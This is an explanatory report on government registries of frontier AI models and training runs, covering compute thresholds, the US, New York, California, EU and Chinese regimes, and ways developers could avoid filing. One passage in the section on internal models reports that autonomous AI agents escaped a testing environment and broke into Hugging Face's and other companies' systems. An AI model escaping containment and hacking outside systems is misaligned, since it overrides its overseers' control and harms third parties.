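# Government registries of AI training runs and frontier models, and how they can be evaded

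## What a registry of AI training records, and how a developer could stay off it

A registry of AI training is a government's record of the largest AI models, or of the computing work that went into them. Developers must file an entry for any model above a size set by law, giving the company's name, a few figures and a contact. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed such a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), arguing that only the companies knew what they were building. The EU has since imposed duties on developers of models whose training exceeds a set amount, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable ("frontier") models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws.

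### Making a large model, and measuring the work

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and software gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. The next phase, post-training, now consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which attempts that earn a good score make similar attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. In deployment, the developer puts the model to work for customers or its own staff. Each use takes more computation. Ostrovsky,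 in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.

Training runs are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a basic calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. People in the field call the total "compute", a word they also use for the hardware. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which newcomers can easily confuse with FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the conversion for one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020. The chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

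Two thresholds for training compute recur in the law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Ostrovsky estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation a second, reaching the higher figure would take about 400 million years.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, estimates 2.1 × 10^25, about a third of that, presumably because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Counting chips and days therefore gives an upper limit on a run's compute, and the true figure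 can be much lower.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public records used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips (the A100's successor, with about three times the performance), used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. Scaling these figures down in proportion to compute gives a rough idea of what a run at each of the two legal thresholds would require.

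| Training compute | H100-hours | H100 chips for a 13-week run | Cost of the compute | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 million | 2,300 | $10 million | 6 GWh |
| 10^26 FLOP | 49 million | 23,000 | $100 million | 60 GWh |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 246 million | 110,000 | $490 million | 310 GWh |

These figures are inexact. Epoch AI had to work from vague public statements by xAI, and GPT-4 seems to have needed nearly twice as much chip time per FLOP as the table implies. Heim and Koessler assumed a cheap rate of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and estimated a cost of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates cover only the final pre-training run, not staff or experiments. Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

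The chips are usually linked by a network into a cluster so that they can work on one task. A training run of 10^25 operations is now small for the owners of the biggest clusters. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could finish that many every month.

### Why governments look at compute

Officials would ideally measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test a model before it exists. However, a developer can estimate the compute needed to train it beforehand, from the model's design and the amount of training data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies make this estimate anyway, because they have to budget for the large amount of money and equipment a run requires. A government can therefore learn of a model before the public gets it, and in principle before training starts.

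Training cost also rises with compute, so a duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP falls on firms able to spend roughly $100 million on a single run and leaves out universities and most start-ups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so a register would be short.

The last attraction is that the hardware is scarce and a few companies hold most of it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer without its own data centres will probably rent from one of a few sellers, and a seller can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. A developer with few chips also cannot make up for the shortage with a very long run, because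 hardware and methods improve so quickly that a rival who starts later on better equipment would overtake it. Epoch AI puts the economic limit on a run's length at about nine months.

Compute is still a crude proxy for how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler defend its use, but only as a first filter to pick out models worth examining.

### A record, with no power to refuse

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the most complete design for a registry. Developers would report every qualifying model to a central database before its public release and check their entries twice a year. Each entry would give the company's details, the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, the hardware, the security measures and any test results. In the version that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, the filing is confidential, and the model and its training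 data never leave the developer.

Even this limited record would be useful, because outsiders struggle to find out how much compute a model was trained with. When Epoch AI searched in 2025 for models above 10^25 FLOP, it found 33 and listed another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. An honest filing would also settle whether GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that year, is above California's threshold. Epoch AI's list puts the model below it, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its separate study of OpenAI's spending instead estimates the size of the cluster and the length of the training run. Even the low end of those estimates, 40,000 H100s for 90 days, would come to almost 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips worked at the same rate as in Grok 4's training, which is well above the threshold.

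A registry gives the government information, whereas a licensing scheme lets it make an activity unlawful by refusing a licence. McKernon and colleagues deliberately keep the two separate because they think safety tests for AI are too immature for a regulator to pass or fail a model on them, and that licensing would slow releases to enforce standards nobody yet understands. Hadfield and colleagues also start with registration, but they regard it as groundwork for licences in fields such as the power grid, if these prove necessary.

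The AI registry proposals resemble the US system for registering drug manufacturers. Manufacturers and repackers must register their establishments with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and list their products and what they do at each site. The agency therefore knows who makes what and where, and can trace reports of side effects to a factory. The FDA separately decides whether a new drug may be sold, based on evidence from trials. The AI proposals would require registration but not approval. The comparison is weaker for models used internally, because a drug earns its maker nothing until patients take it, whereas a developer can use a model within the company for as long as it likes without triggering a duty to register before public release.

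A registry can work much like a licensing system. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to buy its services, and would remove developers from the registry for deceptive filings. A company that was removed would lose its market, much as if a regulator had withdrawn its licence. Unlike a licensing regulator, though, the registrar could act on a false or missing disclosure but not on a judgement that the model was too dangerous.

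### Four ways to stay off

Developers may avoid filing to save time or to escape future regulation, according to McKernon and colleagues. Most schemes depend on what the developer chooses to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of existing rules, found that no jurisdiction it compared had an independent technical way to check that compute figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

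Hadfield and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect a registry to separate scrupulous companies from the rest, because companies that evade such a light requirement would invite scrutiny. That works only if the government learns of unregistered models some other way. For this they rely on customers, who would ask for proof of registration before buying, but that fails when a developer never sells its model.

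A developer who wants to stay off the registry can understate the compute it used, declare nothing, reach the same capability with less training compute, or train or deploy where the law doesn't apply. For example, a fictional company called Larkfield might operate in a country that requires a filing for every training run above 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose first that Larkfield completes a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but tells the regulator, when asked, that it used 9 × 10^25. The reported figure is below the threshold, so Larkfield appears to owe no filing. This lie at least leaves a figure on record, which an inspector can check against chip records, invoices and electricity bills.

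If Larkfield trains the same model but files nothing and hopes that nobody enquires, it leaves no such number. The registry has no entry for Larkfield, just as it has none for a company that has never trained a model. Compute structuring is a more elaborate way to avoid filing, in which a developer splits or disguises the work so that no part of it triggers a reporting rule.

Larkfield might instead adapt a capable model that another firm has published, using a hundredth of the compute that would require a filing. The result would perform much like a registered model, and Larkfield would not have lied or missed a deadline. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to circumvent because, with a given design and method, less compute means a weaker model. They count better methods as ordinary progress. Their argument holds for a developer who starts from scratch, but Larkfield starts from a model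 that another firm has trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability below a threshold. Three build on existing models, and the fourth leaves training unchanged but uses more compute on each answer. A regulator who wanted to penalise any of these techniques would first have to define where efficiency ends and evasion begins, which is harder than checking whether a reported compute figure is true.

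Finally, Larkfield could rent a cluster in a country without a registry, train there, and sell access to customers at home over the internet. It might still have to file, depending on whether the law applies based on the location of the chips, the company or the customers. A ban on using unregistered models would cover its sales at home, but not a model that Larkfield deploys only abroad.

The registry's designer has to make each of these methods difficult or visible, and the size of a training run helps much more with some than with others. To hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, Larkfield must conceal some 23,000 chips for three months, at a cost of about $100 million, and as much electricity as nearly 6,000 American households use in a year. Chip sellers, cloud companies and power suppliers would each have evidence of part of the run, wherever it took place. The adapted model leaves hardly any such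 evidence, and data centre inspections are unlikely to find it, so the rule's definition of a new model has to cover this case.

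## Choosing what to register: developers, training runs, models or clusters

Anyone drafting a registry must decide whether each entry describes a company, a training run, a finished model or a cluster of chips. That choice determines which activities go unrecorded even when every developer files honestly.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, rents a cluster from a cloud company and carries out two training runs above the threshold. One model turns out badly and is discarded. Larkfield uses the other to make a chatbot and a coding assistant, which it sells, and a research assistant that only its own staff use.

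A register of developers would record all of this as one entry for Larkfield, and that entry would look the same if Larkfield had trained ten models. A register of training runs would have two entries, including one for the failed run, but would not show what became of the model that worked. If models must be registered before release, the register would list the chatbot and the coding assistant, perhaps as one entry because they share a parent model, but not the research assistant. A register of clusters would have an entry from the cloud company and might not mention Larkfield.

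The burden on the developer also depends on what is registered. A register of developers needs few updates because a company's name and address rarely change, whereas a register of training runs requires someone to measure each run. Under a register of models, Larkfield also has to decide, each time it updates a model, whether it has made a new one.

### What the two early proposals would collect

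Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers register their models and disclose each one's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They note that governments already register companies, broker-dealers, firms that handle nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, use company registration to explain the legal value of registering. A company must name an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, and a lawsuit or enforcement action begins when someone serves those papers.

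A name and address would be enough for that purpose. Hadfield and colleagues wanted the other fields so that officials could enforce export controls and the restrictions on biological weapons, which requires some idea of what a model can do and who has access to it. They also expected the registry's staff to build up expertise that governments lacked.

McKernon and colleagues' longer list adds whether the model is open-source, where its training data came from, a rough description of its design, its functions and how the developer monitors it after release. Some of these fields would help with forecasting. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and its size, data and compute, so officials with all three figures could estimate what the next generation will be able to do. Other fields would help officials match an accident report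 to a particular model and reach its developer quickly.

A more detailed database would also do more harm if it leaked. McKernon and colleagues warn that training techniques could help a group build a powerful model without the knowledge or tools to do so safely. They therefore want every field to have a stated purpose, and would mostly collect information that developers already have. Developers could also group related models into families and keep information up to date only for the most capable member on each measure. Larkfield would then not have to file for every version of its chatbot. But it would have some say over which models belong together, and the registry could miss a model with an unusual ability that nobody measures.

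Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential filing with the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. They also thought the US government could start without new legislation, because existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might give it enough authority.

### Training runs: the US executive order of 2023

Within four months, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which took a similar route. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes how the order directed the Commerce Department to use that authority, and how the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in September 2024.

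The order's main unit was the training run. According to McKernon and colleagues, developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models with possible military or other dangerous uses, they also had to report current or planned training, who owned the models' weights (their parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, which try to make a model misbehave. The draft rule separately covered large computing clusters. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) had earlier recommended that the government track data centres able to produce frontier models.

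The scheme was legally an industry survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it as an amendment to its regulations on industrial base surveys, saying it needed to know whether models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, companies would notify the bureau every quarter of qualifying runs or cluster purchases, or confirm that they had nothing to report.

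The quarterly confirmation was clever because a company could no longer hide a run simply by filing nothing. A missing form would prompt questions, and a false one would give investigators a signed statement to check.

The duty to report applied to training runs, whether or not the developer released the model. Larkfield would have had to report both the run behind its in-house research assistant and its failed run. The rule applied to US persons, which included companies organised under US law and people in the country, so an American developer couldn't have avoided it by renting chips abroad. A foreign company training abroad was not covered, even if it sold the model to Americans.

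The scheme never had much to record. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model had passed 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final and just as developers were reaching the threshold. Grok 4, released that July, used roughly five times the threshold amount. Hadfield and colleagues were right that a government could start a registry without new legislation, but a president can also revoke a registry created by executive order.

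### Companies: New York's RAISE Act

New York registers developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The original law used spending on compute to determine which developers it covered (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026), while the amended version uses revenue. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's.

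Section 1428, published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The duty applies to a developer that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or the model changes ownership.

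The statement gives the developer's name and every name under which it does business, the address of its head office and of each New York office, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held developer must also list everyone who holds 5% or more of it or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, and few such companies have an owner that large other than a parent company. The ownership details could help officials identify which companies belong to the same group, which matters because the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue.

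The listed fields do not include a model's name, the number of models, a training run or an amount of compute. A developer could therefore train five more frontier models after filing without having to change its entry. Oddly, a developer must file again when ownership of "the frontier model" changes, even though the original statement need not identify any model.

The office that runs the register could ask for more, because under section 1428 the statement must contain whatever information the office requires. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples, which are not exhaustive, include information after a safety incident and copies of developers' safety frameworks. DWT points out that the agency administering California's law lacks such broad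 power to make rules. Adding a compute field in New York would probably need only a change to the form or a regulation, although a company might dispute whether the figure serves the law's purpose.

The register is only now filling up. The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that developers must file by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general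 announced a separate unit to enforce the law.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The list may be the most useful part of the registry, because rivals, customers and employees will be able to see that a company is missing. If the filings were confidential, officials would have to notice this themselves. Registered developers also have a small financial reason to report a missing company, because they share the office's running costs and each absence raises their bills.

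### California and Illinois: publication in place of registration

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses much the same definitions as New York's law but has no register. Instead, large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks on their own websites, and every frontier developer publishes a transparency report there when it releases a new frontier model. Developers also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI describes all three states as having legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

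New York has the same publication duties in addition to its register, and the information about individual models appears in these publications. A transparency report there must give the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. An official could compile a reasonably good list of released models from these reports, but the required items don't include a compute figure, even though a model comes under the law because of its compute.

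Each developer judges for itself whether it is covered. DWT advises organisations to check their training compute and revenue against the statute's thresholds. In California, a company that wrongly treats itself as not covered, by mistake or deliberately, publishes nothing. New York's public list makes such an omission somewhat easier to spot, but an outsider still needs some idea of how much compute the missing company used.

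### Models: the EU's AI Act

The EU did not keep the draft act's public database of foundation models, which Hadfield and colleagues described. Under Article 52 of the final act, a provider must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, normally by passing 10^25 FLOP in training. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of the provider learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, it can be due before training ends.

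The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so in practice it includes a compute figure. Developers must also keep technical documentation of the model's design, data, training compute and training time, which the Commission's AI Office can request. A provider whose model passes the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model that should have been reported but wasn't, it can designate it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets.

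This comes closest to what the two proposals described. Each entry describes a model, the regulator receives technical information in confidence and the public sees a list. Article 52 also ties registration to other duties, which the proposals deliberately avoided. A notified developer must evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. An honest filing in Europe therefore commits a developer to much more than paperwork, which gives it more reason to conclude that its model falls just below the threshold.

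The EU has a separate register for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. It covers systems because of their use, regardless of how much compute went into them.

### Services: China's filing system

China requires developers to file some algorithms with a government registry, which it announced in 2021 in rules on recommendation algorithms and extended with further rules in 2022 and 2023. McKernon and colleagues report that a provider must file within ten days of publication if its algorithm generates new content or has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The filing gives the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The 2023 rules also require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment.

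These criteria do not include model size. A company must register a small chatbot that it offers to the public, but not a far larger model that it uses only for its own research. This fits the registry's aim, which McKernon and colleagues describe as managing AI's effect on public opinion. An official would learn little from the registry about which Chinese companies are training the largest models, because the filings show the products that companies offer, and several products may run on one model.

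The table sets the regimes side by side. The US rule appears as Commerce drafted it, with its duty on runs only.

| Regime | What an entry describes | Who files | When | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, 2024 (dropped) | A training run | US persons above the threshold | Every quarter | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model | Providers of systemic-risk models | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will | Mostly outside |
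| New York, section 1428 | A company | Large frontier developers | Before working with a frontier model in the state, then every two years | Company files; listed fields omit the model |
| California SB 53 | No register; developers publish documents | Frontier developers | At each release | Large developers send risk summaries |
| China's algorithm filing | An algorithm or service | Providers of services to the public | Within ten days of publication | Outside |

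### Where each law applies

A developer can train in one country, keep its headquarters in another and sell in a third, so each regime needs some connection between the developer and its own territory. The EU covers providers that place a general-purpose model on its market, wherever they are based. China's generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the authorities can block a foreign service that breaks them. Coverage under the US draft rule depended on who was doing the training.

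If Larkfield were an American company that trained a model in a country without a registry and sold it only there, the US draft rule would have required a report, but the European and Chinese rules would not. If it were a foreign company selling to Europeans, it would have to notify the Commission but would not have appeared in the US records. A rule based only on a company's nationality or only on where it sells its models misses some cases, but a law could use both.

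New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This would cover a company that trains a model there and sells it elsewhere, so the text is broader than DWT's summary, which describes the act as covering developers that make their models available in New York. Any model on general sale in the United States is likely to have a customer in New York, which should be enough for the act to apply. The models most likely to fall outside it are those that a company trains and uses entirely in other states. If a few employees used such a model from a Manhattan office, the act might apply, depending on how DIGIT interprets "operating".

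California's statute has no such clause, so general principles of law determine how far it applies to developers outside the state. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with a minimally burdensome national policy, and DWT thinks the New York and California acts could be prime targets. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation.

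Registers in different places can be more useful if officials are able to share what they receive. McKernon and colleagues recommend that countries align their forms so that a developer could satisfy several at once, or that they recognise each other's registrations. American states may already be able to share reports. New York's act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry such reports securely between states. A state that receives them would learn about risks at companies already registered in New York, but not about companies that never filed.

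### Models that never leave the company

A rule that starts at release rests on the assumption that a model does no harm before then, which events in 2026 have weakened. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of autonomous AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Spangler's report mentions several cases of agents escaping supposedly sealed tests and hacking other companies.

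The EU's act applies to models on the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, indicates that a company has not placed its own model on the market if it uses the model purely for internal processes, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights aren't affected. Larkfield's research assistant would therefore probably fall outside the duty to notify, though this is arguable if, for instance, staff use it to build the chatbot that Larkfield sells in Europe. China's 2023 rules exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

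New York's law applies to models that a company develops or operates in the state as well as those it releases, so Larkfield would have to register even if it never sold anything there. But the state would get limited information about the research assistant, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to test or develop the model doesn't count. Larkfield could therefore use the assistant for years without publishing a report on it.

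The act partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. California imposes a similar duty. The summaries are confidential, and New York exempts them from its freedom of information law. DIGIT could learn from them about risks inside a company that it could not discover from a website, but the act does not require developers to list their internal models or the models' sizes. If Larkfield assessed the research assistant together with two other models, DIGIT might not know that the assessment covered three models.

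Under the abandoned US rule, training a model would have triggered the report, so officials would have known about the run whatever the developer did with the model. A government that cares about models that developers keep in-house therefore has a strong reason to register training runs, at least the largest ones.

### Who does not have to file

New York's law explicitly exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to researchers. It exempts governments implicitly, because a frontier developer must be a "person", and the act's definition of that word lists individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". A federal laboratory or a foreign ministry that trained a frontier model would not have to file anything, although a private contractor doing the training might. The EU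 act excludes AI for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as models developed solely for scientific research.

The academic exemption matters little while universities can't afford frontier runs. Empire AI is a less clear case, because *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) describes it as a $500 million public-private initiative, and that is about five times the compute cost of a run at the threshold. The consortium's money has to cover much else, and nothing suggests that it plans such a run. But if it did carry one out, a register that exempts it by name would not show the run.

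A register can cover public bodies. New York City has listed its own agencies' algorithmic tools since a 2019 mayoral order, in what McKernon and colleagues call the first significant model registry. Agencies report each tool's name and purpose and the date they began using it. The city records only government use of AI, while the state records only private developers.

New York's register also excludes companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models, as DWT explains. This keeps thousands of ordinary businesses out of a system meant for a handful. It also leaves out cloud companies, even though they hold evidence of their customers' training runs.

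### Registering companies and their runs together

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. This suits a registry in some ways, because such companies are few and hard to hide, whereas models change every few months and a developer can dispute where one ends and the next begins. Once a company is registered, officials know whom to question about everything it trains, including models below the threshold and models that nobody outside the company has seen.

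New York's law registers companies, but a company qualifies only after it has started training a frontier model, so DIGIT still needs to know about a model to know who should file. If Larkfield only adapted another firm's model, it might never become a frontier developer, however large its business.

RAISE Act 2.0, a bill introduced at the end of October 2026, would change which developers are covered and what they report. According to StateScoop, a frontier developer would be covered once it had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, which would bring in well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Covered developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and would have 72 hours to report significant increases in a model's risk or its ability to automate research. State-licensed independent examiners would check their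 safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know now comes from voluntary disclosure or from employees who sometimes put their careers at risk.

The bill would reveal more about what happens inside these companies, but such reports cannot replace a list of runs and models. An official who reads that a company has automated a third of its research will want to know which models it used, how large they are and whether it trained them itself.

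Registering both developers and runs would be more useful than registering either alone. The developer would register once, giving its owners and contacts. It would then add a short line for each run above the threshold, with the planned and final compute and the place of training, and another when it first put the resulting model to use, whether with customers or its own staff. For Larkfield this would mean a handful of lines, including one for the research assistant. A quarterly confirmation like the one in the US draft rule would cover periods with nothing to report. DIGIT may already have the power to require most of this, because the statute leaves the contents of the disclosure statement open.

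## Setting the threshold

A registry of developers and their training runs needs a threshold below which nobody has to file. Lawmakers have chosen powers of ten with little explanation. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 operations justified that number over a larger or smaller one.

Researchers have since given reasons for these thresholds. Heim and Koessler compare them with the frontier, which in mid-2024 was below 10^26, at about 10^25 and above 10^24. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same three levels and describes 10^24 as the most cautious, though it may impose needless burdens.

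| Threshold | Where it appears | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data | US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | The order gave none; biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models |
| 10^24 | An option that Heim and Koessler consider | A wide margin of safety, because the abilities of models behind the frontier are still uncertain |
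| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Probably to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 (revoked); California and New York | To catch the most advanced models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict |
| $500 million in revenue, on top of 10^26 | California and New York | To spare smaller companies the heaviest duties |

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the biological threshold makes sense. Tools that predict protein shapes need so little compute that many laboratories could exceed even a low threshold, and there is little research on whether more compute makes such tools more capable. Data quality seems to matter more.

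### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute as a first filter because it correlates with risk through several steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk because they are more useful to attackers and more people come to depend on them. Each of these correlations is imperfect. A model's score on a task can jump suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

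They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are cheap to comply with or easy to withdraw, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that stricter duties need a better measure or a higher threshold. Other laws already work like this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although that number does not mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that compute should not be used to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

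Hooker thinks compute is too unreliable even for sorting models into tiers. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She credits better data and training methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure. She adds that toxic output and leaks of private data already occur in models far below either threshold, so the policies direct attention to speculative future models instead of the ones people use.

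Her comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. She also compares newer models with older ones. That is good evidence that methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept, but weaker evidence about two models trained in the same year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the relevant comparison and finds that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler would address toxicity and privacy through rules that apply to every general-purpose model or to particular uses.

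Hooker's objection about prediction is harder to answer, because researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities appear at which scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Hooker concludes from such surprises that nobody can know where a threshold belongs, while the law article concludes that each larger model should be examined closely. The law article's reading seems better for a registry, since a filing requirement does not depend on predicting what a model will do, but that reading would be a poor basis for a ban.

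Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, reply to Hooker point by point in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They agree that the existing thresholds lack a scientific justification, and propose to supply one by deciding how many models the law should cover and setting the threshold to match. The Commission would use its power to designate models to cover small but dangerous ones.

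Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers one more reason to train with less compute. Developers already have strong reasons to do so, and Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to put their savings into larger models. A developer planning a run just above a threshold might well still cut its compute to stay below, at least where crossing the threshold imposes heavy duties, as in Europe.

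### How many models each threshold catches

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many more will pass that level from trends in spending on the largest clusters, chip performance and how developers spread compute over models of different sizes. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and divide it among models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

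| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning); about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030 (Epoch AI) |
| 10^27 | None | More than 100 by 2030 (Epoch AI) |

Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold have wide ranges. Epoch AI's scenarios put about 10 to about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, depending on investment and on how many companies can keep up with the leaders. For 2030, the range is 61 to 528. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 103 to 306.

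Even so, in both forecasts the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year, and raising the threshold only postpones this. Models above 10^27 arrive about a year after the first ones above 10^26 and then multiply in the same way. By contrast, Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run so far to capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any trend. Developers use most of their compute on models close to the frontier (in 2023, 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest), so the leading models grow together and pass any fixed threshold.

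These counts include only publicly known models with a new training run. Epoch AI counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further post-training. A legal register might be longer if firms that modify other companies' models had to file. It might also be shorter, because the EU does not regulate a model offered only in China.

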